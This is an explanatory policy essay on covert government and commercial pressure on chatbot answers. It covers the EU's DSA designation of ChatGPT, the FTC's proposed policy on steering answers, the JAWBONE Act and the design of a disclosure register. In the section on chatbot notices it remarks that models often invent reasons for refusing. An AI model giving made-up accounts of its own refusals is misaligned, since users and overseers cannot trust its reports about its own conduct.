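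More information should become available in 2027. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first time it had done so for a chatbot, and gave OpenAI four months to comply with stricter rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI counted about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search features in the EU in the six months to September.

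*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its ads and give approved researchers access to data on risks such as harm to elections. The repository should show who was advertising, which would help with the tests of answer independence described earlier. But it is unclear how far the rules apply when ChatGPT answers without searching the web, so an instruction that affects only those answers might not be covered.

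### The Oversight Board's questions to governments

In 2026, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies, asking about four kinds of contact with AI companies. Two of them, described earlier, would change a model's answers. Asare-Kyei reports that the other two concerned user data, namely obtaining users' prompts (or aggregate data about them) and the model's responses. The board also asked each agency for its legal basis or policy, and for examples of what it had done.

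No agency supplied the information. Three refused, as described earlier, citing cost, security and policing, and commercial confidence. Twelve others said they did not have the information or had no relevant policy, including Britain's Home Office and its communications regulator, Ofcom. Only South Africa's communications department gave no formal response.

The twelve replies are weaker evidence than they seem. An agency can make requests without having a policy on them, and Asare-Kyei's summary doesn't distinguish agencies that had no records from those that merely had no policy. The replies would also miss requests made in unrecorded phone calls. Each reply covers only the agency that sent it, so the one from a German regulator doesn't cover the interior ministry or the police. The board asked no agency in the United States, where most of the large chatbot companies are based.

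India's information technology ministry was among the three Indian agencies that reported having no information or policy, even though it had publicly advised AI companies about untested models in 2024. It also pressed X for stronger safeguards after harmful outputs from Grok, according to Analytics Insight's *EU Orders X to Preserve Grok AI Records Through 2026*. The reply may still have been honest, because officials could have filed the Grok correspondence under social media regulation or read the board's questions as being about something else.

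A records request that specifies names and dates leaves officials less room for interpretation. In January 2026 somebody asked Ofcom (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026) for all its records on Grok and X since the start of December, including minutes of meetings and correspondence. An official can answer that by searching for two names within a short period, without deciding whether a message was an attempt to influence an AI model. An investigator who has detected a change in a chatbot's answers can similarly request records that mention the company and date from the weeks before the change.

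### System prompts, behavior specifications and release notes

Some companies publish documents about how they want their chatbots to behave. These can show what changed, but they rarely show who wanted it.

A published system prompt is the most specific disclosure. If a company adds a sentence about elections, anyone who saved the previous version can find it by comparing the two. Anthropic's transparency page directs readers to system prompts and release notes in its developer documentation. But a published history can be late or incomplete, as xAI's record of Grok's prompts was in July 2025. A prompt edit may therefore have changed a chatbot's behavior even if the history doesn't show it.

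A behavior specification is more general. Anthropic says its specification, which it calls a constitution, gives Claude principles to apply with its own judgment rather than a list of banned topics to memorize. Such a document is unlikely to contain an instruction about one politician, but it provides a standard for judging the chatbot's behavior. If a company promises even-handed answers and its chatbot starts refusing to criticize one party, either the training has failed or another instruction is overriding the promise. Anthropic can revise its constitution without retraining the models already in use, so the newest version may not be the one that shaped a particular answer.

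Release notes give the dates of changes that a company chose to announce. If a chatbot's answers shift on the day of a release note, a general update becomes a more likely explanation. The lack of a note is only weak evidence that there was no update, since none of the seven consumer chatbot companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined discloses which dated version its chatbot uses.

None of these documents is updated on a fixed schedule, so an investigator should save copies every day. Outsiders cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one in use, but they can test it by sending several hundred questions to the company's API with the published prompt added, and the same questions to the consumer app with memory and search turned off. Clearly different answers would mean that the prompt is incomplete, that the app uses a filter or another model, or that some setting differs. Similar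 answers would make a large hidden instruction unlikely but could not rule out a narrow one, because an extra line about a single company would not affect answers to questions about anything else.

### What search and social media records include

The older records are more informative mainly because they describe individual requests. *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, by Maynard, analyzes Google's data from 2019 to the first half of 2025. Maynard was a main author of the Greater China part of Google's report for ten years. For each item, the data list the type of requester (such as a court, the police or the military), the product, the stated reason and what Google did. "Government criticism" is one of the 22 reasons. An investigator can therefore see whether police in one country began targeting YouTube before an election, and how often Google agreed.

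Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describes demands the company faced over 100 pages and profiles linked to Vietnamese opposition groups and activists abroad. Meta found that they broke none of its own rules, but it cites the laws involved and acknowledges that refusing could lead to penalties or restrictions on its services in Vietnam. It temporarily restricted 23 of them in the country, notified the affected users, and did not restrict the other 77. The case study thus gives an investigator of covert pressure most of the relevant information, including the government's leverage, what Meta changed and who was told.

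Lumen, a public archive, holds copies of takedown requests. Twitter's *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content*, written before the company became X, describes publishing copies of government requests there. These copies let outsiders compare the official's wording with the company's summary. However, Lumen depends on companies choosing to contribute, and a request made by phone leaves no document to submit.

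The EU's database of moderation decisions holds the explanations that online platforms must give users whose posts they restrict. It is a poor guide to government pressure because the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to explain restrictions that a government formally orders, and a removal that followed an informal request may appear as the platform's own decision. The database probably won't cover ChatGPT's answers, because the duty to submit explanations applies to platforms that carry users' posts, and the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

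| Feature of the older records | Closest equivalent for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Number of government removal requests, by country and requester | None, except for binding orders in the EU |
| Stated reason and outcome for each item | None |
| Copy of the request | None |
| Notice to the person whose post or page was restricted | None for someone who disappears from an answer |
| Message on the page where a result is missing | A refusal, which may give no reason or an invented one |
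| Accounts of individual government demands | Occasional blog posts |

Some of these gaps come from the way chatbots work. A single request might affect millions of differently worded replies, so a company couldn't list them all or find everyone who would have read the original version. But it could count the requests it receives and record who sent each one, the reason given and how it responded. OpenAI already collects some of this information through its portal.

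## Designing a disclosure rule for changes in model behavior

A disclosure rule would be most effective at exposing covert pressure if it required both officials and chatbot companies to record requests to change answers, because investigators could then compare the two records. The United States has no such rule, but three proposals from summer 2026 contain parts of one: the Oversight Board's recommendations to AI companies, a draft FTC policy, and a Senate bill called the JAWBONE Act.

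A disclosure rule has to specify what triggers a report, who must file it, what it records, who sees it, how soon, and who checks it.

### What triggers a report

A rule that requires companies to report any outsider's request to change a chatbot's answers, whether or not they agree to it, is better than one that requires a report whenever the answers change. Companies alter their chatbots constantly for reasons unrelated to pressure, so a rule triggered by changes would mostly produce reports of routine updates. It would also miss threats that a company resisted.

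A disclosure rule has to separate pressure from ordinary contact. It could cover any request to change what a chatbot says, refuses or cites about an identifiable subject. A minister who asks for a chatbot to stop mentioning a scandal would then trigger a report, while one who asks for "safer AI" would not. But the rule would miss an official who asks for "less biased" answers and expects the company to guess which ones. The JAWBONE Act is broader and covers contacts about a system's expression or the policies that govern it. That would include the official's request, but also many more routine messages.

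Businesses contact AI companies so often that the rule needs a narrower trigger for their requests. It could require an AI company to report a business's request only if the request concerns the chatbot's answers and comes with money, another benefit, or a threat to withdraw one. Buying a labeled ad would not require a report.

The Oversight Board wants disclosure to cover every stage of a model's life cycle, including training and the review before release. Requests made before release are especially hard for outside monitors to detect, because there are no earlier answers to compare against.

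### Reports by companies

In its July 2026 report on ten models, the board recommended that AI companies publicly explain how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output. It also wants them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law.

The board had earlier asked Meta to publish how many government removal requests cited Meta's own rules and how many cited national law. The same breakdown would be useful for chatbots.

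Companies are well placed to report because only they know what they changed. They also get requests from advertisers, state officials and foreign governments, whom a disclosure duty on federal officials would not cover. But a company that depends on an official for contracts or licences has a reason to leave out that official's requests. The board's proposal is also voluntary. Meta has to respond to the board's recommendations, but other AI companies do not.

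### The FTC's proposed policy statement

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed using consumer protection law to make companies disclose when they steer answers. President Trump had told it to address the subject in a December 2025 executive order. The draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies the federal ban on deceptive business practices, Section 5 of the FTC Act. The legal argument has four steps:

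1. AI companies lead customers to believe that their systems try to give accurate, objective and useful answers, within technical limits. As evidence, the FTC quotes the companies' own marketing, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026).
2. Consumers reasonably expect the systems to work that way.
3. A company deliberately designs its system to pursue a different goal and does not adequately disclose it.
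4. The omission is material, meaning that it matters to customers' decisions, and is likely to mislead reasonable people. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out in its comment that the FTC must prove this, though it need not find a particular customer who was deceived.

Under the FTC's policy, ordinary mistakes, or "hallucinations", generally would not count as deception. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists the FTC's examples of steering that might, including changing answers to advance ideological goals, avoid liability under a state law, or respond to political or public pressure. The last example would cover a company that gave in to covert pressure and hid it from users. The company would be liable for the deception, but the policy would not penalize the official who made the request.

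A company could avoid liability by disclosing what it was doing, according to an extract from the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have to make clear that it was prioritizing objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", and a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

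The FTC's main example of a state law that encourages steering is Colorado's AI Act, which the state revised in May 2026. The act can make AI companies liable when their customers' use of AI systems leads to discriminatory outcomes. The FTC argues that companies may distort answers to avoid this liability, and that complying with a state law does not excuse deception. It concludes that federal law overrides Colorado's wherever the two conflict, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

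The FTC's exception for disclosure weakens that conclusion. If a clear notice prevents the deception, a company could satisfy both Colorado and the FTC by following the state's law and telling users that it does.

The commission voted 2–0 to seek comments. The comment period closed on July 31, and the commission does not appear to have issued a final statement since. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. Even after a final statement, the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, and a court would decide whether Colorado's law conflicts with the FTC Act.

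### What the comments said

Several groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, including the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations. Their objections concern accuracy, discrimination and free speech.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Post-training always steers a model's answers, so there is no neutral original to compare them with. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. For example, a model that underestimates how reliably one group repays loans becomes more accurate when its developer fixes the error.

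In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) makes a First Amendment case based partly on *Moody* and adds that the FTC has not identified any deceived consumer. Some commenters were more sympathetic. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) accepts that the integrity of AI answers is a consumer protection issue but argues that the FTC has overlooked a significant source of the problem.

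The free speech objection also implies that the proposal could put pressure on political answers. If the FTC decides which answers reflect an ideological goal, companies have a reason to give the answers its chairman would consider accurate. Missouri's attorney general used a similar theory when he objected to how chatbots ranked Trump. The FTC has also been selective in its warnings. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency singled out companies that train chatbots not to discriminate against particular groups.

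The FTC can reply that it would not ban any viewpoint, since a company could keep its chatbot's slant by disclosing it. But the FTC would choose which companies to investigate, and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. It would be safer to enforce specific factual promises, such as OpenAI's claim that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The FTC could test that claim without deciding which answers are correct.

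### The JAWBONE bill

The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), introduced in June by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would put the main duties on federal officials. As introduced, it would ban them from coercing, or trying to coerce, an AI provider into adding, altering or removing information in a system's answers. Coercion would include implying that the government might take unfavorable action. Courts would consider the tone of the message, the agency's power over the company, whether the message was private, and whether the official said that it had no legal force.

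Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for compensation, legal costs and a court order, but not for punitive damages. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of residents. If the government asked a court to dismiss the case for lack of standing, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days to gather evidence and up to 30 more for good cause. The extra time would help with the problem of proof in *Murthy*. But Congress cannot waive the Constitution's standing requirement, so chatbot users would still have to meet it.

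The reporting duty covers written and oral messages from federal officials to AI providers about what their systems express. Agencies would have to send new records to a portal at least every 120 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the portal and publish a searchable summary of each message, identifying every explicit or implied request to change content. It could redact information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts, but would have to mark the exemption and restore the text once the exemption no longer applied. The senior members of two congressional committees would see the full records.

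The reporting duty would leave out several kinds of contact that matter for chatbots:

- Requests from state officials, foreign governments and members of Congress. Missouri's letters would not appear.
- Lawful investigations and enforcement. The FTC could treat a demand about a chatbot's political answers as exempt, though the exemption does not cover actions that violate the First Amendment.
- Instructions about an agency's own use of a chatbot. An agency's complaint under the "woke AI" order would usually be exempt.
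- Properly classified information.
- The company's reply and any change it made, because the duty covers only messages from officials.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill 18–10 on September 16, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The amendment limited the exemption for investigations and enforcement to federal law. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the bill and emphasizes in *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) that officials would remain free to persuade companies.

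Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to remove AI providers from the bill. She warned that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment could be sued, because no federal AI law covers such a request. But as introduced, the ban applies only to coercion, so a simple request would be legal. Her concern is more convincing if the employee works for an agency that regulates the company, since the company might then fear consequences for refusing even a polite request. The committee rejected her amendment 15–13, but Cruz promised to keep working with her on how the bill applies to AI.

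### Comparing a duty on companies, officials or both

| Who must report | What investigators gain | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | The change itself, and requests from any government or advertiser | Requests that a company hides to stay on good terms with an official |
| Officials | Requests that the company would rather not reveal | Foreign governments, advertisers and what the company changed |
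| Both | Two records to compare | Requests that both sides agree to hide |

Two records also make it possible to estimate how many requests are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. If officials report A requests, companies report B, and M appear in both records, the estimated total is

A × B ÷ M.

Suppose officials report 40 requests from federal agencies, companies report 50, and 20 appear in both records. The estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. The two records contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different requests, so about 30 appear in neither.

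This estimate assumes that a request in one record is no more likely than any other to appear in the other record. In practice, both sides will probably report formal letters and may both omit sensitive phone calls, so the true number of missing requests would be higher than the estimate. Even this low estimate would be impossible with only one record.

### How much a law can make companies disclose

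The First Amendment limits what US law can make companies report. The leading case for technology companies is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in September 2024. A California law required large social media companies to tell the state how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges found that these reports would force companies to express views on controversial subjects, so they applied the strictest constitutional test and concluded that the law would probably fail it. They suggested that California could instead ask companies whether they moderated certain categories of content, without requiring them to define those categories. California settled the case in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce these reporting requirements.

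Courts are more lenient when a law requires plain facts about a product. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, a government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information. That November it temporarily blocked a California law that requires companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but not a related law that requires them to report greenhouse gas emissions. The court did not explain why it treated the two laws differently, but the result is consistent with a distinction between reporting figures and giving an opinion.

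A register of requests should therefore record only facts, such as who asked, what they wanted and what the company edited. It should not require a company to define "political bias" or defend its editorial policy. Even a factual register might face a legal challenge, because a court could decide that a company's dealings with the government are political speech rather than information about a product. Requiring officials to record their official contacts is much safer legally, since a government can generally impose this duty on its own employees.

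### A sample register entry

The two entries below are invented. In the first, a state official dislikes a chatbot's answers about a rent relief program. In the second, a hotel chain wants to pay for recommendations.

| Field | State official | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Deputy head of a state housing department | Hotel chain, through its advertising agency |
| Legal basis | None cited | Not applicable; the chain offered $2 million a year |
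| Change sought | Stop telling users that the program has spent only 40 percent of its budget | Recommend the chain first in answers about hotels in Lisbon |
| Company response | Refused to remove the figure, but added a warning that it may be out of date | Refused to change answers; sold the chain labeled ads |
| Part of the system changed | System prompt, one sentence added | Advertising layer only |
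| Dates | Phone call March 3; change March 9 | Email March 4; ads began April 1 |
| Affected topics | Rent relief and the state housing budget | Hotels in Lisbon |
| Evaluation results | Answers giving the figure fell from 82 to 47 percent; a similar measure for other states' programs went from 80 to 79 percent (400 questions each) | Recommendations rose from 12 to 13 percent on accounts with ads and stayed at 12 percent on others (1,500 questions each) |

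The evaluation results matter most in the first entry. The company says it refused to remove the figure, but the warning apparently led the chatbot to leave it out far more often. After subtracting the 1-point fall for other states, the drop in how often the chatbot included the figure is 34 points, with a margin of error of about 8. A reader who saw only the company's response would think the official had mostly failed.

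The advertiser's entry lists the payment instead of the legal basis. The company might reasonably ask to publish a price range, because competitors could use the exact amount. The 1-point difference between the two kinds of account is within the margin of error of about 3 points, so there is no clear sign that the ads affected the answers. If the company had accepted the offer, it would also have had to label the affected answers, since few travelers would check a register before booking a hotel.

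### Who sees it, how soon, and who checks it

The public could see entries like these, while independent auditors would also see the full correspondence and the text of any edits. The Oversight Board also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction, company policy, government request or informal pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer. The notice would name the place and the restriction. Meta adopted a similar practice in 2024, after the board recommended it, and began telling users when it removed their posts because of a government request.

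Chatbot notices are harder to design. The model should not write them, because models often invent reasons for refusing. If a company added a filter, the filter could trigger a fixed message linking to the register entry. If the company changed the model in post-training, no separate rule runs when the model answers, so the company would have to show the notice on every question about the subject. Some users would then see it above answers the change didn't affect, and many would learn to ignore it.

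Disclosures should appear in the public register soon enough to be useful before an election. Under the JAWBONE Act's 120-day limit, an agency could wait until December 30 to report a request it made on September 1. A better rule might allow 30 days normally and seven days in the two months before a national vote. Companies may not have finished their evaluations by then, so they could file the basic facts first and add the results later.

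Under the bill, each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would check compliance at least every two years. Their independence is limited, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. The White House would also run the portal that publishes its own officials' requests. An office outside the executive branch would be a better choice, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Outside researchers could also check for changes in chatbot answers that have no matching entry in the portal.

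### How the rule could fail

Employees could easily leave out phone calls, because the JAWBONE Act relies partly on them to report their own contacts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants a clear penalty for those who do not comply. A stronger rule would require both the official and the company employee to file a short note on each call within three working days, so that if one left it out, the other's note could reveal the omission. This would take staff time and might discourage useful calls about real errors. Some officials would probably send messages through lobbyists or donors instead.

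A company could also file an entry that reveals almost nothing, such as "discussed civic information". The rule can prevent this by requiring the exact words of written requests and the text of any prompt before and after the change. But publishing every filter rule would help scammers avoid the filters. Companies could keep those details in a sealed change log, open to auditors but not to the public.

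To stop the company from secretly rewriting the log, it would publish a short code for each entry on the day it was made:

codeₙ = H(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

Here H is a hash function, a calculation that gives a completely different code if even one letter of its input changes. Each code also depends on the one before it. If the company later rewrote entry 40, the codes for that entry and every later one would no longer match the published codes. This makes later edits detectable, but it cannot show that an entry was truthful or complete when it was written.

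If a company softens its answers before anyone contacts it, there is no request to report. Auditors with access to the sealed log and internal messages might find the reason, such as a manager's note to avoid a subject until after a Senate hearing. The law would have to protect the auditors from retaliation by the company and bar them from passing its documents to officials without a court order. The audits would be expensive, and staff might stop writing down their real reasons. Forcing a company to open its editorial discussions to outsiders would also invite a First Amendment challenge, so the access might have to be voluntary.

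Too many reports could hide the important ones. If 20 serious requests are mixed with 9,980 trivial ones, someone who reads 500 at random should expect to find only one serious request. The register could publish full entries for requests about politics, public officials and paid recommendations, and give only a count of the rest. Companies might then misclassify embarrassing requests as trivial, so auditors should check a random sample of the requests labeled trivial. If 2 percent of these are misclassified, a sample of 200 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one misclassified request (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

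Security exemptions are hard to avoid, because some requests concern real threats. The bill excludes properly classified information, so the public might not learn how many requests were made under the exemption. A better rule would require publishing the number immediately and the details after 180 days, unless a judge approved a longer delay. But if an official made a secret request on September 1, voters would not learn the details until the end of February, months after a November election. A shorter delay would inform them sooner but might expose an ongoing investigation.

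Officials could also misuse the register. An official could use a public list of companies that refused requests to choose whom to punish, then accuse a company of filing inaccurate entries when the real complaint was about its chatbot's answers. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by allowing penalties only for missing or false facts, and only with a court's approval. The bill would also let companies report coercion through the portal, which would forward valid complaints to an inspector general and senior members of both parties in Congress within 15 days. But these protections would slow enforcement, and a company that feared retaliation might still not complain.
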